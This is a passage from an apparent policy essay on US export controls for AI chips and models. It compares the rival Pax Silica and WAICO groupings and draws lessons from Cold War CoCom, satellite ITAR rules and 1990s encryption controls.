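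The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre needs American permission before it starts renting chips above the threshold to such customers. Data centres that already served them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. An Emirati company with a building in Abu Dhabi must therefore ask Washington before it rents a large part of its computers to a Chinese client.

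Chinese companies that could not import the best American chips were renting them in other countries, and BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop them from getting around existing restrictions this way. The rule's legal basis is open to doubt. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought controlling remote access required a new law. That bill had not passed the Senate by 22 November. BIS has gone ahead without it, and describes the rule as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement within the government.

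Trump's tax on overseas data centres has not taken effect, and The National was still calling it a threat on 26 November. Mollman's *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (2026) reports that at a press conference on 20 November he first said American companies would not be allowed to build data centres in other countries, then said they could but would pay "a tremendous tax". His reason was that China "will take all of them". He also said his administration would stop a project in Finland, where Google plans to invest $15 billion. AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* notes that he gave no details of enforcement and had not yet told his officials. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026) points out that Congress has the power to tax and that Democrats take control of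 both chambers in January.

Even so, a company deciding where to spend $15 billion has to consider the chance that he means it. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, responded that American companies have their own reasons to build abroad, because keeping all their infrastructure in one country makes it vulnerable. He is probably right that they will want to, but the tax, if it came, would fall on those companies, and Marles could only offer them something in return.

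### How a host could get more protection

Defenders of the hubs can accept most of this but reply that it describes countries that did not prepare. A country that runs open-weight models on its own computers and has contracts guaranteeing access to the best closed ones would be in a better position than Britain was in June.

Open-weight models offer the most reliable protection. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist. Officials can track a chip by its serial number, but a published file can be copied to thousands of places within a day. For some work, an open model may be good enough. When Anthropic repeated the tests in Amazon's report, Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot's open-weight family, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. But that was a narrow test of simple flaws, and it is weak evidence of how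 open models would handle the harder tasks for which people pay for the best models. A hospital could use an open model during a dispute, but a software company competing with Americans who still had Fable 5 might lose customers.

Local computing protects a country only until it needs new chips. A Swiss company that owns its machines is still less exposed than one that rents them from Amazon, but it also needs a good model to run on them.

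Contracts are the weakest of the three if they only promise service. Anthropic had customers around the world and cut them all off within hours, because no contract excuses a company from obeying its home government. A better contract would require the developer to deposit a copy of the weights with a custodian in the host country, who could run the model for local customers if the service stopped. The deposit would be lawful if the transfer needed no licence. But the June order restricted transfers within foreign countries as well, so a custodian who later used the copy would risk American penalties. The developer would also have to trust an outsider with its most valuable asset.

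The host could pass a law requiring the custodian to go ahead. Since 1996, a similar European Union law has forbidden European companies to comply with certain American sanctions. When the United States restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, the French oil company Total left Iran anyway because it had far more to lose in America. A custodian for model weights would therefore need to be a company with no American business and preferably no need for new American chips.

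Commercial pressure may have protected Britain more than anything its government did. Rozenshtein wrote in June that Washington wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry, and investors warned that the ban was giving Chinese developers time to catch up. This pressure is stronger when customers have alternatives, so open models and local computers may help a country even if it never has to rely on them. But the protection depends on how the White House weighs lost sales against a perceived danger, and a more frightening jailbreak could easily change that judgment.

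A court could settle part of the question by ruling on whether remote use of a model is an export. If the court ruled that it is not, and the Senate did not pass the Remote Access Security Act, a developer could keep serving London from Texas through another such dispute, though the president would still have his emergency powers. Only an actual confrontation could show whether a host country can hold out when the law is against it. A developer or custodian would have to keep a frontier model running on computers in the host country after the developer's home government had ordered it to stop. Anthropic complied in June, so Britain never had to decide whether to protect anyone who refused.

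## Whether countries can stay outside the American and Chinese groups

A country that cannot protect a developer from Washington might still avoid depending only on the United States by buying American chips and running free Chinese models on them. But the United States and China each lead a group of countries, and either could object if a partner joined the other's group. In August 2026, maps of a "new Cold War" showing the two groups spread online. Azattyq Asia's *Pax Silica или WAICO* (2026) notes that only Kazakhstan had joined both.

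### What members sign

Pax Silica is based on a short declaration that the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed in Washington on 12 December 2025. *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025) commits them to very little. They "encourage efforts to partner" on everything from minerals to frontier models and will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. They also agree to cooperate in protecting sensitive technology and resisting unfair trade practices. The declaration contains no deadline, budget or penalty, and Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2025), calls it non-binding. It does not mention China or forbid members from joining other groups.

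A tougher version of the Pax Silica Declaration appears in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*. In it, signatories seek to build "only trusted" networks and data centres, free from the control of "countries or entities of concern". Those words are missing from the Australian copy and from the Government of Lithuania's *Pax Silica Declaration*. The difference matters to a country like Kazakhstan, which already works with Chinese companies on telecommunications and data centres. That work would be hard to reconcile with the tougher version, but it does not clearly violate the softer one.

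The AI Opportunity Statement of June 2026 is a separate and even looser document. Its signatories say they want regulation that favours innovation, joint research and more investment in data centres, and will "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack", according to the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. A country can sign it without joining Pax Silica, as Bahrain did, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). The two documents are easy to confuse, but ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counts 35 signatories of the statement and 25 of the Pax Silica declaration by August. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan as Pax Silica members.

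Pax Silica mostly gives its members a better chance at investment and joint projects. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that some Indian commentators hoped or feared it would be a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. Bean notes the opposite criticism, that the group is unfocused and leaves out important countries such as Canada and Mexico.

WAICO has a firmer legal basis. It is an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai, created by an agreement that 29 states signed on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Its main functions are to harmonise technical standards, help systems work together and support open-source development, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a body of communications authorities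 in the former Soviet region. The founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Laos, and The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Georgia, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), bringing the total to 37.

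Members of the Chinese group hope for a voice in setting standards. Countries don't need to join to get Chinese money or models, since anyone can download an open-weight model. China has given grants or loans for projects that use AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, far more than have signed up, according to Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*. The Chinese ministry's account of the agreement mentions no duty to buy Chinese technology or refuse American technology. A month before the signing, China said it welcomed all parties, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

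The Chinese group is open to every country even though it has a treaty, while the American group has no treaty but its leader talks about loyalty. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in Business Standard's report that this is because China has to court third countries to build a coalition, whereas the United States already has a network of powerful allies and can be selective.

### The letter about choosing sides

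On 14 August Reuters reported, in a story carried by The Indian Express, that the State Department had drafted a letter telling the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement to "choose deliberately" and warning that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The draft described signing the Pax Silica Declaration as a commitment that "cannot be held alongside" membership in overlapping groups with conflicting demands. It did not name China. An American official, speaking anonymously, told Reuters that "you can't have it both ways".

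The draft letter goes beyond the declaration, since nothing in the Australian or Lithuanian text makes membership exclusive. A government that received the letter could fairly reply that it had never agreed to exclusivity. Washington could answer that a group built on trust may exclude anyone it no longer trusts. Because the declaration is non-binding, a member has no legal right to stay.

Reuters could not establish when the department meant to send the undated draft or whether officials might change it first. The department would not comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents". No public report has confirmed that the department sent the letter. China's embassy in Washington said that politicising trade and technology would "only stifle global AI advances and serve no one's interests".

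By late October the State Department was saying much the same on the record, telling reporters that a country could not be a trusted partner while it was "substantively engaging" in efforts to promote a rival vision for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. This is slightly softer than the draft, which objected to membership itself. The State Department might decide that a country that signed the WAICO agreement and then did little with it was not engaging "substantively".

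### Kazakhstan joins both

Kazakhstan has long tried to work with rival powers without depending on any one of them. Kemelova (2026), in *Experts*, thinks AI may now test this policy in a new way. On 25 June 2026, Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica declaration and the AI Opportunity Statement in Washington (Government of Kazakhstan, *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure*, 2026). Three weeks later he signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai.

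Kazakhstan has not left either group since the leak. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, published on 22 October, still lists it as the only Pax Silica signatory that also belongs to WAICO. Kazakhstan has also continued to work with American companies. On 2 October, Kazakh telecoms companies signed an initial data centre agreement with a local arm of Firebird, an American developer and Nvidia partner. The government is planning a $10 billion data centre complex with Firebird at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining town, and says it will hold 100,000 AI chips. It wants the first 186 megawatts running in 2027. Business with China also continues, and Kazakh officials put Chinese direct investment in 2025 at a record $2.8 billion.

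Kazakhstan can bargain with its critical minerals, which the United States wants to stop buying from China. If Washington expelled Kazakhstan, it would lose a supplier it celebrated only in June. Kazakhstan's cheap electricity also helps, now that data centres have become unpopular in parts of the United States.

Kazakhstan has joined both groups, but it depends more on the United States than this suggests. Both of its national supercomputers run on Nvidia chips, and the first started late because the country had to wait for an American export licence. Its two main Kazakh-language models are built on weights that Meta published. Washington could punish Kazakhstan by delaying the licences for Ekibastuz, without expelling it from any group. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, says that "everyone is hedging" but that her country is in a "very precarious spot". The Times of Central Asia's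 *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) warns that joining both groups could become consequential.

### Where the neutral hubs stand

Most of the neutral hubs have already joined the American group.

| Country | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Signed December 2025 | Not a member |
| Singapore | Signed December 2025 | Considering joining |
| United Arab Emirates | Signed January 2026 | Not a member |
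| India | Signed early 2026 | Not a member |
| Saudi Arabia | Not among the members named in June 2026 | Not among the founders named |
| Switzerland | Not among the members named in June 2026 | Not among the founders named |

India does not market itself as a neutral hub as the others do, but it has a long tradition of non-alignment and has also signed on to Pax Silica. The entries for Saudi Arabia and Switzerland are less certain because they rest on partial lists. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) names 21 members, including the European Union but not Saudi Arabia or Switzerland. In January, Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs Pax Silica, said talks with Saudi Arabia were in their "early stages" (The National, 2026).

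The European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration for the whole EU in June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Ireland and Austria, which are militarily neutral, therefore also have a connection to the group, whether or not they sign for themselves.

Singapore helped launch Pax Silica and says it is also considering joining WAICO. If it did, the United States would face a much harder decision than over Kazakhstan, because Singapore hosts American AI companies, manages some of Asia's most important data routes and has spent decades earning Washington's trust. Expelling Singapore would damage the American group, but letting it stay would make the rule against double membership hard to apply to anyone else.

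Saudi Arabia uses both American and Chinese technology, apparently without joining either group. Its state-owned company Humain has a deal with Nvidia for advanced chips, and in September it unveiled a platform built on an open model from a Chinese company. This arrangement depends more on the US chip licence than on group membership, and so far the United States has not made the licence conditional on avoiding Chinese models.

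The United States has previously sorted countries by their access to AI chips without forming a group. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a rule that would have let 18 close partners, including Britain, buy advanced chips fairly freely while capping sales to most other countries. Switzerland was among the capped countries, along with Singapore, India and the Gulf states. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply with it. For the Swiss, the rule was a warning that a rich democracy outside an alliance can face tighter limits on buying chips even if it has done nothing wrong.

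### How G42 chose

The Emirates began to move into the American group through G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI firm. G42 used Huawei equipment and held shares in Chinese technology companies, including ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. American officials feared that chips sold to G42 would help China. In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company could not work with both sides and was phasing out Chinese hardware. By February 2024 it had sold its Chinese holdings. In April Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42.

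The American government did not authorise G42 to buy advanced chips until November 2025, when it allowed the company up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors. By then the Trump administration had replaced Biden's more cautious one, so G42's divestment alone did not secure the licence. But it is hard to imagine Washington approving the sale if G42 had kept its old suppliers and shareholdings.

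The choice restricted the company much more than the country. Alibaba still runs data centres in Dubai, and the Emirates still trade heavily with China. In effect, the Emirates gave up Chinese ties only in the part of their economy that needs the best American chips.

In February 2026 G42 proposed a system that would continuously show where its American chips were, who controlled them and whether their use was authorised, according to Middle East AI News. Earlier arrangements relied on occasional audits. The company presented the system as a model for other Pax Silica countries. It would be more useful to Washington than a signed declaration because officials could check whether the chips were being used as agreed.

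In November 2026 nine American partners, including the Emirates, pledged to safeguard sensitive AI technology. The National's one-sentence mention of the pledge does not give its terms or name the other eight. If the pledge only repeats the declaration's general language on protecting technology, it changes little. If it commits the partners to track chips or refuse certain customers, it would turn a diplomatic group into something closer to a system of export controls, with the partners doing much of the enforcement. The United States had a similar system during the Cold War, and neutral countries took part.

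### What CoCom asked of neutral states

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, started work in Paris in 1950. Its members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and later Japan and Australia. They agreed on lists of weapons, nuclear goods and advanced industrial products that none of them would sell freely to the Soviet bloc. CoCom had no founding treaty and could not punish its members, yet it lasted until 1994. Its survival is a reason not to dismiss Pax Silica just for having a non-binding declaration.

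CoCom, the Western embargo on the East, did not bind neutral countries. An American company could sell a computer to a buyer in Stockholm or Zurich, who could sell it on to Moscow. The United States could not force neutral countries to join, but it could refuse to sell to them. This was a serious threat during the Korean War, when many materials were scarce. In the Hotz-Linder agreement of 1951, Switzerland agreed to stop exporting the most sensitive goods to the East and to hold other strategic exports to their usual level. Sweden reached a similarly discreet understanding with the Americans.

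A Swiss company that wanted an American machine asked its own government for an import certificate, and in return promised not to re-export the machine without permission. American authorities licensed the sale after seeing the certificate. If the company later tried to ship the machine to Czechoslovakia, it would be breaking Swiss rules, and Swiss officials would deal with it. This arrangement gave the United States enforcement in a neutral country and let the Swiss buy American machines without publicly taking orders from a Western committee.

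In the 1980s the Reagan administration pressed neutral countries to tighten their export controls further. In late 1983 Swedish customs officers stopped containers of American VAX computer equipment on their way to the Soviet Union, which showed how useful neutral ports were to smugglers. Austria and Sweden tightened their rules on re-exporting foreign high technology in the mid-1980s. A 1985 amendment to American export law gave countries outside CoCom nearly the same licensing treatment as members if their controls were comparable. By the end of the Cold War the United States counted Sweden, Austria and Switzerland among CoCom's "cooperating countries".

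The three countries kept their military and diplomatic neutrality. None of them joined NATO or took a seat on the committee, and all of them kept trading with the East in goods that were not on the lists. Austria had been buying Soviet gas since 1968. All three wrote the restrictions into national law and practice, so that each could say it was protecting its own access to technology rather than joining an embargo. But they largely lost their neutrality in technology. They enforced lists they had no vote on, and American influence reached beyond trade with the Soviet bloc. In 1978 the Carter administration stopped Sweden from selling its Viggen fighter to India because the engine was based on an American design.

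Finland went further in keeping ties to both sides. In 1973 it signed a cooperation agreement with Comecon, the Soviet bloc's economic organisation, and a free trade agreement with the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU. The United States still later treated it as a cooperating country on export controls. The West understood that Finland had a special need to keep peace with its Soviet neighbour, but its case is the nearest Cold War parallel to Kazakhstan's double membership. It suggests that the United States can accept a partner that takes part in the other side's organisation if that partner keeps American technology from leaking.

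The import certificate has modern counterparts in G42's tracking system and in the November rule that makes foreign data centres ask Washington before renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers. But a neutral country that gave up Chinese technology and investment in return for American chips would lose much more than Switzerland did in 1951. The Soviet Union sold gas and raw materials but had little advanced technology that Sweden or Austria would have missed, whereas China has capable open-weight models, telecoms equipment and a great deal of money to invest.

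CoCom also never controlled anything like an open-weight model, which a ministry in Astana or Riyadh can download without going through customs. The CoCom bargain could satisfy American officials if they mainly want to keep their chips and know-how away from China. But if they also want to keep Chinese models out of partner countries, CoCom offers less guidance, because it never had to keep out a rival's technology.

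### Whether membership is exclusive

Countries have so far been able to join both groups without penalty from either. China invites every country to join its group. The United States has threatened to make countries choose, but it is not known to have punished any that didn't. In September, The Times of Central Asia found that belonging to both groups had not stopped Kazakhstan from developing projects with both the United States and China.

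Only one country has joined both groups. Much of this separation can be explained without fear of punishment, since Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus were never going to join an American technology group, and Germany and Japan had little reason to join a Chinese one. But some countries may have avoided joining both because they already expect to be punished for it. The countries to watch are those that could plausibly join either group, and several of them still want to join both. Mari Pangestu, an economic adviser to the Indonesian government, which joined WAICO, says "we should be able to be part of both" and choose the best system.

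Membership has also given countries less access than a bloc would be expected to provide. The June export order cut off British customers, although Britain had signed the declaration at the launch. In November the Commerce Department added Singapore, another of the first signatories, to the countries that need a licence for advanced chips, alongside the WAICO founders Brazil and Indonesia. Saudi Arabia obtained chips without appearing among the members. Membership is therefore a rather poor predictor of access. Washington's view of what will happen to a particular shipment of chips seems to matter more, and G42's history suggests that a company's Chinese ties weigh heavily in that judgment.

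Kazakhstan will be the clearest test. If American licences for Ekibastuz arrive on time while the country remains an active member of WAICO, a middle power with useful minerals can evidently belong to both groups and keep the benefits. If the licences stall and officials cite WAICO, membership will in practice rule out belonging to both, even without formal notice. Delays alone would prove little, since Kazakhstan waited for a licence before WAICO existed.

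If Singapore joined WAICO, that would test whether a trusted partner can do what a mineral supplier does. Switzerland would test whether a country can stay outside by joining neither group. For that to work, it would need to keep buying the newest chips and using the best American models on the same terms as Pax Silica members, including during a crisis. Beijing could also add pressure. If it goes ahead with its limits on foreign access and reserves the best Chinese models for WAICO members, countries outside both groups could end up with worse access to both American and Chinese technology.

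## Whether defence controls drive an industry abroad

Washington can bargain with countries like Kazakhstan because nobody else sells chips as good as America's. Critics of export controls think that using this advantage erodes it, because when a government restricts what its companies may sell, foreign customers look for another supplier, and eventually one emerges. Advocates of neutral hubs add that the restricted companies may leave the country too.

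These are separate predictions, and the evidence for them differs. The United States put strict controls on commercial satellites and encryption software in the 1990s, long enough ago to see whether foreign rivals grew and whether American companies moved.

### Satellites after 1999

For most of the time since 1976, the United States has treated commercial satellites as weapons, requiring a State Department licence to export them under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). In 1996 the government moved them to the Commerce Department's looser rules for goods with both civilian and military uses. Soon afterwards a Chinese rocket failed while carrying an American-built satellite. Two American companies, Loral and Hughes, allegedly helped the Chinese work out why this launch and an earlier one had failed. Members of Congress feared that the advice would improve China's missiles,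 and Congress put satellites back under ITAR from 1999.

ITAR also covers any foreign product that contains an ITAR-controlled part, as the law firm Milbank explains in *ITAR Reform a Work in Progress*. A French satellite with a single controlled American chip therefore needed American permission to travel to a Chinese launch site, which the US government would not give. In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space began marketing an "ITAR-free" satellite, supposedly built without any such parts, which customers could launch from China.

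American manufacturers then lost ground. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014) cites an official 2007 study in which the American share of world satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63 per cent in 1996–98 to 41 per cent in 2002–05. Alcatel's share rose from around 10 per cent in 1998 to over 20 per cent in 2004, according to The Space Review.

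Estimates of the damage vary widely. The 2007 study estimated that lost foreign sales averaged $588 million a year between 2003 and 2006. The Aerospace Industries Association, which lobbied for looser rules, claimed damage of $21 billion for 1999 to 2009 in a statement carried by Space War's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components* (2012). That is about $2 billion a year, more than three times the official figure.

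Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*, doubts that the controls caused the fall. His best evidence is that the American share was returning to its old level by 2009 and reached 69 per cent in 2013, while satellites were still under ITAR. He also points out that the industry records revenue in the year of launch, usually at least three years after the sale. Much of the 63 per cent in the late 1990s therefore came from satellites ordered in the early 1990s, when ITAR also applied.

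The satellite market was also in trouble for reasons other than the controls. Satellite makers worldwide took in less than $10 billion in 1999, down from $11.8 billion the year before. The trade magazine Via Satellite (2000), which reported these figures, said the controls were certainly hurting American companies but that it might be impossible to say by how much. A shrinking market need not reduce one country's share of it, but the satellite phone companies that went bankrupt in these years, Iridium and Globalstar, were American, so their collapse may well have hurt American manufacturers most. Europe also had its own reasons to build up a space industry, including jobs and a navigation system independent of America's GPS.

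The 69 per cent also needs some caution, because satellites are few and expensive, so a handful of launches can sharply raise one year's share. Hoffner does not separate out satellites built for the American government, which foreign companies have little chance of selling. Even so, the recovery casts doubt on the gloomier forecasts. By Hoffner's figures, market share was already recovering in 2011, when William Reinsch, who led a trade association and had once run export controls at the Commerce Department, called the loss permanent (Via Satellite, *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry*, 2011).

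The "ITAR-free" satellites also turned out to contain parts covered by ITAR. SpaceNews reported that in August 2013 Thales Alenia Space, which had taken over Alcatel's satellite business, announced that American suppliers had been misclassifying components since about 2000. One of them, Aeroflex of New York, agreed to pay $8 million to settle 158 alleged violations. According to SpaceNews, it had shipped 100 custom chips to France between 2001 and 2003 for Thales's Spacebus 4000 satellites, which were then launched from China.

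Export Law Blog's *U.S. Threatens Thales Alenia Space over “ITAR-Free” Satellite* describes how Thales resisted the American investigation by invoking a French blocking statute, which restricts what French companies may hand over to foreign authorities. The law slowed the investigators, and the State Department eventually cleared Thales itself of wrongdoing. But the company gave up the product line, which was Europe's best-known attempt to escape American controls and had depended on American parts throughout.

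In 2014 the US government moved export licensing of less sensitive satellites back to the Commerce Department. The change was not a clean test of how much ITAR had hurt American satellite makers, because Congress kept the ban on sales to China, the main market for "ITAR-free" satellites, and the American market share had recovered before the reform.

There is much less evidence that American companies left. The Bureau of Industry and Security surveyed the space industry in 2012 and 2013 and received 3,780 responses. Of the respondents, 128 said the controls had helped create foreign competitors, but only 19 said they had moved production or research abroad. (Hoffner's table of the same survey gives 23.) Most of the 19 had set up a separate foreign facility. Far more companies, 336, had avoided exporting products that ITAR covered. One large company refused to sell magnets to a Canadian satellite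 supplier because it found the rules too hard to decipher, even though the supplier assured it that the magnets were not controlled.

Some knowledge did move abroad. One company said it survived by licensing its technology overseas, which it expected to create a competitor later. Of the universities that used the export control system, 28 per cent had changed their research because of the controls, compared with 9 per cent of commercial organisations, probably because the deemed-export rule covers what universities share with foreign students. The respondents disliked the rules and had some reason to exaggerate their effects, so the small number of relocations they reported is more convincing.

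### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message with a secret key, which is a very large number. An attacker who knows the method can try every possible key. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so a 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion, and each extra bit doubles the work. Going from 40 to 56 bits makes the search 65,536 times longer, and at 128 bits trying every key is infeasible.

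Until 1996, the United States classed encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits as munitions. The Clinton administration then moved non-military encryption to the Commerce Department and allowed exports of up to 56 bits if the manufacturer submitted a plan for "key recovery", according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. Products with key recovery let an authorised third party, such as the police, obtain the key, so foreign customers were not keen on them. In January 2000 the government largely replaced these limits with a review before sale and reports afterwards.

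The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) says export controls on encryption had two purposes, to delay the spread of strong encryption and to give the government a way to monitor and influence commercial products. The growth of a foreign industry therefore didn't mean the policy had failed by its own aims, as long as the industry grew more slowly than it would have without the controls.

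In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (1999), Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues tried to count the encryption products made outside the United States. They updated a survey that had found 656 by December 1997. In about three weeks, they found 149 more by posting requests to newsgroups and mailing lists and searching trade magazines and the web, for a total of 805 products from 35 countries. At least 167 used strong methods such as Triple DES, and the researchers thought foreign products were on average as good as American ones.

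Foreign companies used the American rules in their advertising. The Estonian firm Cybernetica promised long keys and no back doors. The British company JCP called exported American products "crippled". The German firm Brokat built much of its business on selling banks stronger encryption than they could get in an exported American browser. A committee advising the US government said in 1998 that Brokat had half the European market for internet banking software.

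Brokat is fairly good evidence that controls can create an opportunity for a foreign company. The count of 805 products is weaker evidence, because it includes tiny products as well as successful ones and nobody knows how many would have existed without the controls. Hoffman and colleagues did not test this, but they thought the expertise already existed in many countries and noted that foreigners had submitted 10 of the 15 candidates for the next American encryption standard. Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of their work.

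Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar repeated the exercise 17 years later in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (2016). Readers of Schneier's blog and newsletter helped compile about 600 products, and the researchers found the rest through Wikipedia, app stores and web searches. The final list had 865 products from 55 countries, 546 of them from outside the United States. The United States had the most, with 304, followed by Germany with 112.

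The surveys can't show that the rival industry shrank after the controls ended, even though the count of foreign products fell from 805 to 546. Both counts are lower bounds, the surveys used different methods, and very few products appear in both. Schneier and colleagues suggest that people need fewer local products now that they can download software from anywhere. They also say the 1999 survey showed that the controls did nothing to reduce foreign availability, which is a stronger claim than Hoffman's team made.

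The 2016 survey is better evidence of how easily encryption development moves between countries. The company Silent Circle moved its headquarters from the United States to Switzerland in 2014. That same year, the anonymous developers of TrueCrypt, a free disk-encryption program, abandoned it, and other programmers continued it as separate projects in France, Germany and Tanzania. But American companies still made the most products and the most widely used ones.

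### What a Swiss address was worth

Silent Circle was following an old sales strategy. For decades the Swiss company Crypto AG sold cipher machines to governments that did not want to buy them from a great power. In 1970, American and West German intelligence secretly became its joint owners. Schneier on Security's *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* (2020) recounts how they rigged the machines so that they could read customers' messages. People had suspected this for years before the press published passages from the CIA's internal history in February 2020.

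The Swiss state's part in the affair matters more for neutral hubs. The GPDel, the parliamentary committee that oversees the Swiss intelligence services, found in *Fall Crypto AG* (2020) that the foreign intelligence service had learned the truth by autumn 1993 but told no defence minister until 2019. The federal police tried in 1994 and 1995 to find out who owned the company, but gave up without an answer. The Swiss service later used the weaknesses, with American consent, to read foreign messages itself. The committee concluded that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for what Crypto AG did.

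It also explained that a spy agency would want a Swiss company because Switzerland's neutrality makes foreigners trust its companies more. Swiss law still permitted such an operation in 2020, provided the foreign agency ran it together with the Swiss service to collect information about other countries.

The Swiss government apparently never received weakened machines from Crypto AG. The committee thought it mattered that Swiss officials could inspect the machines and influence their design. In its view, this was possible only with suppliers that developed and built their products in Switzerland. But *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020) adds that a second Swiss company, Omnisec, sold less secure devices even to Swiss federal agencies and the bank UBS, according to the broadcaster SRF. A foreign ministry that bought from either company could rely only on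 the fact that the company was Swiss, and a customer who chose an AI model because its developer was based in Switzerland would be in the same position.

The RISC-V Foundation had stronger reasons to move to Switzerland. It maintains an open standard for the basic instructions a processor understands, which anyone may use to design chips. The foundation began in Delaware in 2015 and grew to more than 325 members, including Qualcomm, Alibaba and Huawei, according to the South China Morning Post's *US-based chip-tech group moving to Switzerland over trade curb fears*. Its chief executive, Calista Redmond, announced the move in 2019. Fierce Sensors' *RISC-V moves to neutral Switzerland over trade disruption* reports that the board's vote was unanimous and that members around the world had said they would be "a lot more comfortable" if the foundation were not an American entity.

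The RISC-V Foundation moved to Switzerland because it feared future controls. Washington had not restricted the standard, as Tom's Hardware's *RISC-V Plans to Move From the US to Switzerland* notes. This is the strongest example for the hubs' advocates, but only the foundation's legal seat moved. The foundation publishes documents and licenses a trademark, so it could change countries without any member moving engineers or factories. American companies that worked on the standard still had to obey American export law.

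### Researchers and companies on the move

The net inflow of AI researchers to the United States fell by more than 90 per cent between 2022 and 2025, according to Stanford's AI Index for 2026, and by 80 per cent in the last year alone, according to Swissinfo. Switzerland gains more researchers than it loses and is among the top five destinations.

These figures don't show that defence controls are driving people out. More researchers still move to America than leave it, and Swissinfo links the fall to the Trump administration's restrictions on immigration and work visas. The data also end before the dispute with the Pentagon and the June order, which temporarily barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using its best models. If that order frightened foreign researchers, the effect should begin to appear in the figures for 2026. Even then, a few dozen people who know how to manage a very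 large training run could move abroad without noticeably changing the index's total.

Two companies have left Switzerland to be nearer to defence customers. Destinus, which makes drones and hypersonic aircraft, moved its headquarters to the Netherlands in late 2024. Its founder, Mihail Kokorić, told the Swiss magazine *Bilanz* that with a Swiss holding company, Destinus could not have benefited from the NATO and EU orders it hoped for. Auterion, which began at ETH Zurich and makes software for flying drones, moved to Munich and to Arlington, Virginia, near the Pentagon.

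Destinus is stronger evidence than Auterion because its founder, Kokorić, cited Swiss export controls, although the company later told Swissinfo that it also wanted to be near partners and suppliers. Auterion did not say whether the controls had influenced its decision. Neither company moved everything. Kokorić said the Swiss staff would not be affected, and Auterion kept its civilian business in Zurich.

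Swiss arms rules have put off customers much as ITAR did. Switzerland bars exports of military equipment to countries at war, and some European governments began to avoid Swiss defence companies after they had trouble getting ammunition for Ukraine. In 2026 the Swiss parliament relaxed the rules for 25 friendly countries. So strict controls can push companies out of a neutral country too, and in these cases the companies moved towards the military.

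### How frontier AI compares

| | Satellites | Encryption software | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of entry | High, but Europe already had manufacturers | Low enough for small teams | Billions of dollars a year |
| Dependence on American parts | High, even in "ITAR-free" models | Low | Very high for chips, and often for cloud services |
| Ease of copying | Low | High | High for published models, low for the ability to train new ones |

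In 1999 Alcatel was already an established manufacturer with about a tenth of the world market, so it could pick up customers put off by the American rules. Neither Switzerland nor Singapore has a developer in that position, and Leicht doubts that even a group of allied countries would pay to build a frontier model. Chinese developers are much closer to Alcatel's position then. If American controls drive away customers, China is more likely to gain than any neutral hub, at least until Beijing restricts foreign access to its own models.

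Dependence on American parts is a bigger obstacle for AI than it was for satellites. Thales needed a modest number of specialised chips from companies like Aeroflex, and for about a decade it could believe, or at least claim, that they were not subject to export controls. A frontier developer needs many thousands of advanced processors, mostly from Nvidia, which are well known to be American. China has had a strong incentive to replace them since the United States tightened its chip controls in 2022, yet Epoch AI still expects Huawei's output in 2026 to be a small fraction of Nvidia's. This could change over a longer period.

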